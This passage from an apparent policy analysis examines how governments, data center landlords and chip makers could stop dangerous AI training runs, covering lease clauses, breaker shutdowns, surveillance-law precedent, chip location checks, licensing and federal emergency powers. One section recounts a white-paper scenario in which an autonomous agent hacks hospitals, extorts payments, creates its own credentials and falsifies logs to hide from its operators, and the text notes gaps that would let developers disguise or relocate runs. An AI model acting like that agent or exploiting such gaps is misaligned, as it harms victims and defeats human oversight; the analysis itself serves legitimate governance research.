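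Private companies sign a newer document, the Universal Terms. TermScout's *Equinix Universal Terms Review & Rating*, an outside summary, lists much the same grounds and adds suspension to prevent material harm. According to the summary, Equinix cannot terminate merely for its own convenience, so a landlord uneasy about a tenant's work would have to find a breach.

Other landlords' terms are similar. Centersquare's *Customer Master Services Agreement* (2024) lets that data center company deny entry, disconnect outside networks or suspend power after a tenant misses a second due date. Verizon, which resells Equinix space, gives a customer who draws too much electricity 72 hours to cut back. After that it may charge double for the excess or suspend power. Digital Realty's *Colocation Service Availability Metric* caps a tenant's total draw at 80% of its main allotment, but the only penalty it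 states is the possible loss of compensation for outages.

None of these clauses mentions dangerous computation, so a landlord that wanted to stop a training run would have to stretch one of them. The one-hour clause, which forbids the tenant to create "a threat to safety", would let the landlord act quickly, but a court would probably read it as a rule about faulty equipment. Its examples are fire and other hazards, and its remedy is for the tenant to fix the problem or let Equinix's technicians fix it at their usual rates. A lawyer could still argue that training a dangerous model creates a threat to safety.

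The acceptable use policy is a better fit. It forbids using Equinix's services to process material that is illegal, harmful or "otherwise poses a threat to the public", partly at Equinix's discretion. Equinix could suspend a tenant under this policy without waiting 30 days. The tenant would reply that the main contract gives it 30 days to remedy a breach and prevails over the policy if the two conflict. Equinix has some answer, since the policy describes its remedies as additional to those in the contract. A large AI developer would probably avoid the argument by negotiating the policy out of its lease.

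### Government orders and customer data

The Equinix contract deals with government orders mainly in its force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent performance. The clause covers war, floods and "any law, order, regulation or other action" of a government authority. If a binding stop order required Equinix to cut a tenant's power, Equinix would not be in breach for obeying and would owe no outage credits. The tenant would still have to pay its bills, because the clause does not excuse payment. A landlord with this clause therefore has little financial reason to fight an order.

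The clause protects the landlord only when the order compels the landlord to act. An informal call from an official would not clearly count as an event beyond Equinix's control. According to TermScout, the Universal Terms cap Equinix's liability at 12 months' fees, except in cases of willful misconduct. A tenant that lost weeks of training because Equinix complied with an informal request would plead willful misconduct. The landlord's lawyers would therefore ask for a written order citing its legal authority, because the clause itself does not give the government any.

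Equinix can do less for a government that wants information. Under its contract, supplying the space "does not involve any access" to data the customer stores or processes. Equinix does not monitor customers' equipment or the traffic on their cross-connects. Its acceptable use policy disclaims any duty to look for violations, but Equinix reserves the right to investigate suspected ones, cooperate with authorities and name the customer responsible. The contract also lets Equinix disclose confidential information when a law or court order requires it. Equinix could tell an investigator who rents the cage, who has entered it and how much electricity it uses.

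Equinix does run computers for some customers. Its *IBX Policies* include terms for a managed private cloud and a "Managed AI Factory". A customer of such a service may have handed much of the management layer to Equinix, so a government should ask which product the customer bought before assuming that Equinix is only a landlord.

### How a landlord would shut a tenant down

The landlord would begin with its own records. Every order for space lists the tenant's location, and the billing system should link that location to particular power circuits. But the order for space may not name the developer, because a neocloud or reseller may have rented the space. If a government order named only the developer, the landlord's staff could be unable to find a matching customer.

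The staff would then trace the circuits. Electricity normally passes through a transformer, switchgear and batteries before it reaches the distribution panels that feed the racks. Backup generators also connect ahead of the panels. A landlord can therefore cut off grid, generator and battery power together by opening breakers at the panels, whereas a utility can cut off only grid power. A few designs put small batteries in the racks, but these last minutes at most.

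A tenant with redundant power has two circuits from separate supplies, so its cabinets keep running if one fails. Equinix promises such tenants less than 26 seconds of lost power a month. To shut down such a tenant, Equinix's electricians would have to open both circuits and lock the breakers open so that nobody restored power by mistake. Equinix scripts and reviews maintenance before its staff carry it out, and they would want a written plan for this too. With a plan ready, a crew could probably cut power to a cage in minutes and to a large hall in an hour or two. They would leave the cooling running at first, because the chips stay hot after the power is cut.

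The last step is to keep the tenant's people out. Equinix normally controls the badge reader on the cage door and keeps a camera inside the cage, pointed at the door. Some tenants replace these with their own systems, and Equinix could not cancel their badges for the cage. It would still control the entrances to the building, and it has the right to enter the cage in an emergency. It could also unplug the cross-connects and tell its technicians to refuse the tenant's requests for help.

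Once a landlord has decided to act, its shutdown need not be much slower than a cloud provider's. Most of the delay would come from the decision, as it did at Microsoft. The case for premise 3 is stronger on crudeness and legal uncertainty than on speed.

Shutting off the power is crude because breakers control racks, and the landlord doesn't know which jobs run on which racks. If the tenant identified the racks used for the training run, electricians could cut power to those and leave the others on. Otherwise, they could guess or cut power to every rack. Cutting a few at random might interrupt the run, since its machines depend on one another, but the developer could restart it on the remaining racks, much as Meta repeatedly restarted Llama 3's training.

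The landlord cannot see what the tenant's computers are running. It might recognize a training run by its steady draw of electricity, but it cannot tell from the meter which model the tenant is training or whether the government's order covers it. If the tenant replaced a forbidden job with a permitted one, the landlord might not notice.

The landlord also cannot preserve the tenant's data in a known state. A sudden loss of power wipes the chips' memory, including all progress since the last checkpoint. Files on disk usually survive, but if the tenant encrypted them and the working keys were in memory, nobody can read them without the tenant's cooperation. A regulator trying to establish what the developer had been training could lose good evidence. Warning the tenant would allow an orderly shutdown, but it would also give the tenant time to copy the checkpoints elsewhere.

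Terminating the contract can work against a government that wants the computing to stay stopped. Under the Equinix terms, a tenant must remove its machines within ten days after termination. If it does not, Equinix may remove them and send them back. The developer could then install its chips in another building. Suspension works better because the machines stay where they are without power. But the contract gives Equinix an express right to withhold equipment only when the tenant has not paid, so a stop order would also have to forbid removing the machines.

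### The surveillance-law precedent

The question of when a data center company must help the government against its customers has already come up in American surveillance law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies send directives to companies that meet the law's definition of an "electronic communication service provider". Before 2024, that definition covered telephone and internet carriers, email and cloud companies, and other communication services with access to messages in transit or storage.

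In 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the program largely in secret, ruled that one company fell outside this definition. A review court agreed in 2023 and left any change to Congress. The government redacted the company's name, its business and much of the reasoning from the public versions of the opinions, but press reports described it as a data center company. A colocation landlord could argue that it also falls outside the definition, because its contracts disclaim access to customers' data.

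The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act expanded the definition in April 2024 to include any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" wire or electronic communications. The new definition excludes businesses that serve primarily as hotels or other public accommodations, dwellings, community facilities or food service establishments. Data centers fit none of these exceptions. A landlord with keys to the tenant's cage and technicians on call has access to the equipment, even if the landlord cannot read the data stored there.

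Critics objected that the new definition reaches far beyond data centers. Almost any business has access to a router or a server, and critics cited office landlords, security guards and cleaning contractors as examples. Senator Ron Wyden called the change a dramatic expansion of surveillance power. Supporters said the government needed to close the gap the courts had found. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the type of company in the court case, but the promise is not in the statute and a later administration could drop it. Senator Mark Warner, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the definition, but Congress left his amendment out of that year's final defense bill.

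Goitein (2026) criticizes the wider program in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, arguing that the law has allowed the government to evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. The authority lapsed on June 12, 2026, after attempts at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties (Associated Press, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). McKinney (2026), in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, welcomed the lapse on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group.

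Collection under Section 702 did not stop, because the court had approved a one-year certification in March and the law allows collection to continue until a certification expires (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Companies must therefore keep complying, presumably until March 2027. In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill.

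Even a full renewal of Section 702 would not let the government order a landlord to stop a training run. The section is for collecting foreign intelligence, and its targets must be foreigners outside the United States, which rules out an American developer in Texas. A company that receives a directive must help the government obtain communications secretly and with "a minimum of interference with the services" it provides to the target. Cutting the target's power would violate both conditions. Courts that read the old definition narrowly in a surveillance case are also unlikely to infer a duty to stop computing that the statute does not state.

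The episode is more encouraging as a model for new legislation. Congress took about a year after the second ruling to write a definition broad enough to cover data center landlords. A duty to cut power would suit these companies better than a duty to assist surveillance, because they can open a breaker without touching anyone's data. Congress would still have to decide who may give the order and on what evidence. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds that lawmakers calling for AI kill switches have left unclear who would use them and what they would shut off. Congress would also need to draft the definition carefully, because reusing the surveillance one for stop orders might impose a duty meant for Equinix on an office landlord with a server closet.

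### A harmful agent in leased space

The landlord's position changes when the danger comes from a finished model instead of a training run. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines how American authorities could stop an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. It concentrates on systems in active use, which need far less computing than training does. Such a system could fit in retail colocation space too small for a large training run.

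In one scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent, which acts on its own over long periods, runs on leased capacity at a colocation data center. The agent breaks into several hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments from them. It also creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer cannot intervene because it kept no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

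The firm can still halt the agent through the management layer if someone convinces it that its logs are false, but the landlord has no logs of its own to compare them with. The rent arrives on time and the machines cause no electrical trouble, so the landlord has no ordinary reason to look into the cage. The landlord would probably learn of the attacks from a victim or the police, and would then have to weigh their account against that of a paying customer who believes nothing is wrong. Because the firm sells cyber operations, it might also explain the suspicious traffic as work for a client.

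Contract law would be less of an obstacle here than with a training run. Equinix's acceptable use policy expressly forbids hacking and allows suspension, so a landlord with similar terms could act on good evidence without waiting for a court, though it might still refuse for fear of being wrong. Colgan and colleagues put a shutdown by the data center operator fourth of six escalating responses, after the developer and the firm using the model have failed to stop it. They warn that the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could overcome these obstacles, but the agent would keep working during the time it took to get one.

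The fifth response on their ladder is compelled network disconnection, and the last is cutting off grid power, which they consider a weak backstop because data centers have on-site backup power. They rate network disconnection as difficult because the authorities must reach many private companies and a single missed path can defeat it. At a single colocation cage, however, disconnecting the network looks like a better first move than cutting the power. The landlord installed the cross-connects and bills for them, so it should know most of the wired paths out. Unplugging them would stop the agent from reaching its victims from those machines and leave its memory intact for investigators. The landlord would still have to check for wireless links and for any carrier's line missing from its records.

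A training run would continue through the same disconnection, since most of its traffic stays inside the building. Disconnecting the cage also would not cancel credentials the agent had created elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other machines. If the agent had already copied itself to a second data center, the authorities would have to find that site and start again with another landlord.

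## Monitoring private sites and controlling chips remotely

A self-built site has no cloud provider that could show billing records to a regulator, but the developer keeps more detailed records of its own. Its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, logs who submitted each job and when it ran, and its engineers closely follow every large training run. A government would have difficulty relying on these logs because the developer writes them itself and no independent party verifies them.

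An inspector could check the logs against evidence that is harder to fake, such as electricity use. If the logged jobs would draw 300 MW and the meter shows 900 MW, the developer has left something out. But this test would miss a forbidden run logged under another name, because the electricity use would match. Catching that would require someone who could examine the machines' work directly, or an employee willing to report it.

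### Reporting rules

Executive Order 14110 briefly required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it had. The requirement covered machines in a single data center that shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and could together perform 10²⁰ operations a second in AI training.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, so a cluster needed about 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold, roughly what Colossus 1 had in September 2024. Developers also had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the threshold would reach that total in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40%.

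In September 2024 the department proposed collecting these reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The department had proposed a different rule for cloud providers in January 2024. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), it would have made them report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. The proposal defined a "training run" as a transaction with a computing provider, so training by a developer on its own machines did not count.

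The revoked order is the better model for private sites because its duty came with possessing the machines, whether or not there was a sale. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, similarly recommends that developers report their stocks of hardware, as well as their models' capabilities and any incidents.

The table compares the two American measures with the main later ones.

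| Measure | Who must comply | Covers a developer's own site? | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reporting, 2023 order | Anyone with a large cluster | Yes, until the revocation in January 2025 | Location and computing power |
| US customer-identification rule, proposed in 2024 | Cloud providers with foreign customers | No | Customers' identities and some training runs |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Sellers and holders of exported chips | Not an American developer's site in the United States | Which foreign data centers serve Chinese companies |
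| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Risk assessments and safety incidents |
| EU AI Act | Developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market | Yes, wherever the site is | Computation and energy used in training |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centers in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power | Yes | Installed power, energy and water use |
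| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025 | Data centers of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW if they serve only their owner | Yes | Security measures and incidents |

No federal rule seems to have replaced the American cluster reports. The newest federal measure took effect on November 19, 2026, and closes a gap in export controls. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could rent them in a country such as Malaysia.

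The new rule requires a license when a seller knows that exported chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The rule combines the computing power of data centers that share work, so an operator cannot avoid it just by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings.

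The threshold of 760 chips is much stricter than the 100,000 in the 2023 order, but it applies only to computing for customers from certain countries. An American developer training its own model in Texas has nothing to report. The same developer would leave more of a record by building in Malaysia. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries where the government fears smuggling, and it exempts American companies only if the exporter reports the shipment.

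Congress is considering another bill, the Remote Access Security Act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) predicts that it would require more identity checks by cloud providers, which would again leave out a developer with no customers.

California's SB 53 covers companies that run their own AI data centers, because it applies to whoever trains the model. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not require a list of clusters or give the state a right to inspect them.

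The EU AI Act works in a similar way. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training finishes. The developer must also document how much computation and energy it used. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and evaluate the model, but the Act gives it no express power to enter a data center outside the EU, such as one in Texas.

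Europe's Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners and operators to disclose the size and energy use of data centers inside the EU, whoever uses them. But the EU's cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, regulates companies that provide data center services to others and leaves out data centers that a company runs for its own purposes.

The British bill would cover in-house sites above 10 MW and let regulators inspect them. Inspectors would be checking for weak security, but they would at least learn how large each site is and who runs it. Britain seems to have no law requiring developers to report training runs, and its AI Security Institute has relied on voluntary agreements to test models before release.

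### What outsiders can see

A developer cannot hide a site the size of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. The images show the cooling equipment on the roofs and beside the buildings. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power the building can use. Epoch AI checks this against permits for backup generators and substations. It then estimates the site's computing power from its electricity capacity and the type of chip.

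The first step has several sources of error. Some cooling units are spares, and a photograph of a finished roof does not show whether the racks below are full or switched on. Company figures can also be misleading, as the gap between 750 MW and 1.2 GW at Milam County suggests.

Converting power into computing adds another large error if the observer does not know which chips are installed. Colossus 2's 946 MW would run about 730,000 H100s, at roughly 1.3 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the server's power. The same power would run about 520,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which are around two and a half times as fast, so together they would match 1.3 million H100s. An observer who knew the power exactly could still be wrong about the computing by a factor of nearly two. Epoch AI's August estimate of 1.1 million H100 equivalents falls within this range.

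That is accurate enough for many purposes. A government could easily tell whether Colossus 2 exceeds a threshold of 100,000 H100s. It would have more trouble with sites of 80 to 150 MW and would want reports from their owners.

Sales records offer another way to count chips. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and Barnett considers tracking new chips considerably easier than finding those already sold. But the buyer may be a leasing company, as with the Valor vehicle at Colossus 2, so the invoice may not list the user. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Barnett worries most about large numbers of untracked chips in small or hidden facilities, where satellites are less useful.

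None of these methods shows what the chips are computing. Colossus 2 runs work for SpaceX, Anthropic, Google and Reflection in the same buildings, and satellite images cannot distinguish one company's work from another's. A steady draw of electricity can suggest a training run, but if the site also serves users, whose demand varies with the time of day, the meter measures only the combined power use.

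Outside observation is more useful after a stop order than before one. If a government orders a 600 MW training run to halt, the site's power use should drop by hundreds of megawatts, and the utility can confirm this within minutes. If the site generates its own power from gas, the utility's meter won't show the drop, but the gas supplier still measures the fuel. The developer could keep power use high by running permitted work on the same chips, so the check is reliable only if the government orders the chips to sit idle.

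In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate how ready each method of control is. They find no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers periodically or monitoring them continuously. They give the same high rating to a group of data center controls that includes classifying workloads from external measurements. That rating seems generous for classification, because total power use reveals little about a site that runs a mix of workloads.

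Inspectors inside the building are therefore the closest replacement for a cloud provider's records. Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at nuclear power plants, and there are few enough sites of this size to make that affordable. Inspection teams would need people who can read a scheduler's logs and compare them with the traffic between machines, as well as a law that lets them enter the site.

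### The chip maker as a substitute for the cloud provider

Nvidia supplies the chips for most of the sites discussed so far and writes much of the software those chips depend on. If it could monitor and stop the chips remotely, it would be the outside party that a self-built site lacks, according to premise 2. Nvidia can currently monitor some of the chips if the operator cooperates, but it says it cannot stop any of them.

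#### Location checks

Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, dates from December 2025. Data center operators install a program that sends information about their GPUs to a dashboard on Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes the tool as opt-in and notes that this limits its value against smugglers.

The tool estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies to Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. The chip first proves its identity by attestation, answering a challenge with a secret key stored in the hardware. The servers then measure how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Texas takes 10 milliseconds, the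 reply came from at most 1,000 km away. An operator can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot appear to be in Texas unless someone has stolen its key.

Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States on November 30, 2026. The Commerce Department can use the results in audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, about a quarter of the number planned for Abilene.

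Nvidia announced this three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about smuggling. Senator Tim Scott, the chairman, opened the hearing by complaining of smugglers, foreign intermediaries and "remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The requirement stops at the American border because the political pressure on Nvidia is about chips reaching China.

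Location checks add little at a developer's own site in the United States, because the location of a site like Colossus 2 is already public knowledge. They would be more useful after a shutdown, when Nvidia could detect that a developer had moved its chips to another building, provided that the tool was still running.

#### Turning chips off

Nvidia told CNBC that Fleet Intelligence does not let the company or anyone else disable chips, and that "there is no kill switch" (CNBC report, reposted by Vietnam Star). In August 2025, Nvidia had also said that the government should not require a kill switch (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)).

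Nvidia's main objection is that a remote switch would be a security weakness in every chip. A hacker or hostile government that learned to use it could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI developers. This is a serious argument against a secret switch that works instantly on chips everywhere. It is weaker against a documented switch that works only inside a few very large training clusters, though an attacker who turned off a whole data center campus would still do great damage.

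Nvidia also has to reassure foreign customers, who have good reason to look for another supplier if they believe the US government can turn off their data centers. China's cybersecurity regulator summoned the company to ask whether its products contained backdoors, and The American Bazaar links that questioning to American calls for chip verification.

Even without a kill switch, Nvidia has some influence over chips it has sold. It signs their firmware, and the chips will not load an altered version. Nvidia could therefore write an update that limited what a chip did, but the operator decides whether to install it. Nvidia also sells software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines. This software reduces performance when it cannot obtain a valid license, so it is a working example of remote licensing, but a developer training on whole machines doesn't need it.

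Nvidia could also withhold spare parts, technical help and future chips. Losing future chips would badly hurt any developer over a year or two, but it wouldn't stop the developer's current training run. Nvidia has a further reason to avoid a shutdown in Ohio because it has guaranteed the campus.

At Google's own sites the chip maker is no outsider either, because Google designs the chips it trains on.

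#### The Chip Security Act

The main bill on chip monitoring is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us. In November, Rehman reported in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that Congress was negotiating the act's inclusion in the annual defense bill, with a final text due in December.

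The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to verify that exported chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. An August 2025 version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) applied the requirement before chips were exported or changed hands abroad, so it did not cover chips that stay in the United States. An earlier draft accepted methods including on-site audits, certificates from an American company in control of the chips, and timed signals like those Fleet Intelligence uses.

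Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections. If the owner can predict them, it can move the chips before the inspectors arrive. She also points out that inspections are one option among several, so the department could choose a different method and never visit. Both criticisms seem right, and anyone drafting a similar law for domestic sites should provide for short-notice inspections.

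The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its decision to impose location checks on foreign neoclouds makes it more believable.

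The bill would not help a government stop a training run. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the AI safety lobbying group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Supporters use this clause to answer Nvidia's objection, but it gives up the power to disable chips remotely, which would have let Nvidia act in place of a cloud provider.

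#### Chips that need renewed permission

Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps authorizing them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists "offline licensing" among the mechanisms for its pause button. In the usual design, the chip needs no internet connection. It has a protected counter and the regulator's public key. The regulator signs a license for a certain amount of computation on that chip, and the operator loads it. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works and stops when the allowance reaches zero.

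A license for 6 × 10²⁰ operations would last an H100-class chip about a week at full speed. The regulator could therefore stop a training run within about a week by declining to sign the next license. Shorter licenses would make stopping faster but increase the risk that a lost file or an office closure would halt a data center. Each license would also need an expiry date, because otherwise a developer could save up unused allowances on idle chips.

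Licensing is slower than a cloud provider's switch. It is also no more selective than a landlord's breaker, because it stops everything running on a chip. But it has a large advantage over every other option considered so far, which is that it could keep a run stopped as well as interrupt it, because an unlicensed chip would not work in another building or for another owner.

Barnett proposes a related requirement that next-generation chips prove their location in order to function. He wants the mechanism always on, because a mechanism that operators can disable proves little. Other designs would cap the total computation a chip may perform. Still others would let chips exchange data at full speed only within an approved group, so that nobody could combine small clusters into a large one.

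None of these designs is ready for use. In 2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis gave hardware-based location tracking and hardware-based monitoring their lowest rating, meaning that both lacked even working prototypes. Fleet Intelligence has since made location checks practical in software, but Barnett (2026) says that monitoring what chips do is still at the stage of prototypes and demonstrations. The hardest requirement to meet is resistance to tampering, because a developer at its own site has the chips for years, with skilled engineers and nobody watching.

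| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | Effect on a developer's own training run |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by Fleet Intelligence | In use; compulsory only for neoclouds outside the United States | Shows where chips are |
| Signed firmware | Standard on Nvidia's data center GPUs | Could limit chips, if the operator installed the update |
| Software that slows without a license | In use for GPUs divided among virtual machines | None if the developer does not use that software |
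| Chips that must prove their location to work | Designed only | Would stop chips in unapproved places |
| Offline licensing | Designed only | Would stop chips when permission ran out |
| Caps on computation or on cluster size | Designed only | Would limit how large a run could become |

A requirement for new chips would also not cover existing ones. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips sold before a mandate would soon be a small share of the total. They would still be enough to train a dangerous model, since Colossus 2 alone has eleven times the computing power that the 2023 order treated as large. The Ohio campus is a better opportunity for a mandate, because its first machines are not due until 2028.

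### Privacy and constitutional objections

American critics of monitoring rely mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Lu considers rules that would make cloud providers inspect customers' encrypted data. The amendment does not restrict a private company that searches on its own initiative, but it does apply to a company that searches mainly to help the government, because that company is acting as the government's agent. Courts have accepted laws that require internet companies to report child abuse images they find, partly because those laws do not require the companies to search for the images.

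Lu concludes that the government may collect objective measurements, such as how much computing a customer used and for how long, but that demands for encrypted content may be unconstitutional. She criticizes the 2024 proposal for asking providers to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, which they could hardly do without examining the model. The law professor Orin Kerr takes a different view of encryption and has argued that encrypting data does not by itself create a constitutional right to privacy in it.

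When a developer builds its own site, there is no cloud provider for the government to turn into its agent, so the government would have to search the developer itself. The Fourth Amendment protects commercial buildings, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a hotel must have a chance to contest a demand for its guest register before it faces a penalty. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining, but AI is not yet one of them.

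Officials can obtain an administrative warrant for a routine inspection under a statute without evidence of a crime, which makes the warrant requirement easier to meet. If the developer objected, a first visit might take days to arrange, which is tolerable for keeping records but slow for an emergency. Congress could also require developers to consent to inspections as a condition of a license to operate large clusters, though a developer would probably challenge the condition in court.

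The government has firmer legal support for observing a site from outside. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. The Court left open whether using satellite technology unavailable to the public would require a warrant, but anyone can now buy the kind of satellite images that Epoch AI uses. The government can also obtain utility bills and chip invoices more easily than a developer's own files, because American courts give less protection to business information that a company has shared with someone else.

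Lu also argues on free-speech grounds that forcing a provider to write decryption software is compelled speech, since courts have treated code as a form of expression. Nvidia could make the same argument against an order to write firmware that disables its chips. The government would reply that such firmware controls a machine and expresses no opinion, much like the software that limits a car's emissions. Lu thinks that reporting routine computing data is probably constitutional, so the free-speech objection is much stronger against a remote switch than against a return to cluster reporting.

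## Government orders addressed to the developer

Where no cloud provider runs the machines, a stop order has to go to the company whose employees can log in and end the job. For SpaceX's own work at Colossus 2, that company is SpaceX. In Ohio it will probably be OpenAI, even though SB Energy will own the building. No federal statute expressly lets an official halt a training run, so an administration that wanted to halt one today would have to use a law written for another purpose.

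### Existing federal powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, has the broadest wording. Once the President has declared a national emergency, he may "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" the use of property. This wording would easily cover switching off a cluster, but the threat behind the emergency must arise "in whole or substantial part" outside the United States, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property.

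A model that an American company trains in Tennessee will usually not meet the first condition, however dangerous it is. The government would need a foreign element, such as evidence that foreign spies were about to steal the model. The second condition is easier to meet than it looks, at least at OpenAI's new sites, because SB Energy is a subsidiary of SoftBank, a Japanese company, and the Treasury Department's sanctions rules count indirect interests in property. A President could therefore argue that IEEPA lets him forbid the use of the buildings in Ohio and Milam County. Courts may be skeptical of this argument. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include the power to impose tariffs.

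The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 for the Korean War, clearly applies to domestic industry. It lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense, and require companies to fill defense orders before other orders. President Biden's 2023 order used the act's information-gathering power to require the cluster reports described in section 4. Congress meant the allocation power mainly for getting things made, but in 1951 the government used it to halt the manufacture of color television sets and save scarce materials for the military.

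A President could try something similar by reserving a whole cluster for defense work, which would leave no machines for the training run. A court might call this a pretext if the military had no use for the machines. The order would also keep the chips busy, so nobody could confirm from the electricity meter that the run had stopped. The act protects companies from damages for obeying, so if SpaceX had to break its contracts with Anthropic and Google to comply, those two companies could not sue it for damages. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so the government's lawyers would first have to check that they were in force.

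Export controls can be imposed fastest, but they apply least well to a training run. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items", where "in-country" means within a foreign country. Training a model in Memphis involves none of the three. However, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An order covering an unfinished model could therefore bar a developer's foreign engineers from working on it. That might badly disrupt the run, but the American staff could continue it.

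The department can impose a license requirement by writing to a single company. Its August 2022 letter to Nvidia immediately stopped sales of the company's best chips to China. The 2018 act exempts such decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court.

A court injunction has the strongest enforcement. Under the federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if "immediate and irreparable injury" would occur before that side could be heard. The order binds the company's officers and employees, and anyone who knows of it and is "in active concert or participation" with them. An engineer who restarted the run, or a landlord who knowingly helped, could go to jail for contempt.

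But the government needs a legal claim to bring to the judge, and no statute forbids training a dangerous model. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the Justice Department won a restraining order within about a day against a magazine planning to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed that kind of suit. Without a comparable AI law, the department might argue that the training run was a public nuisance, but it would have to prove the danger of a model that did not yet exist. The Supreme Court's decision in *In re Debs* (1895) upheld an injunction against leaders of a railway strike without relying on a statute, but a modern judge would probably hesitate to extend that case to a data center.

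| Power | Does it cover training inside the United States? | Speed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Only with a largely foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property | Same day, once the President declares an emergency | About $380,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more; up to 20 years in prison if willful |
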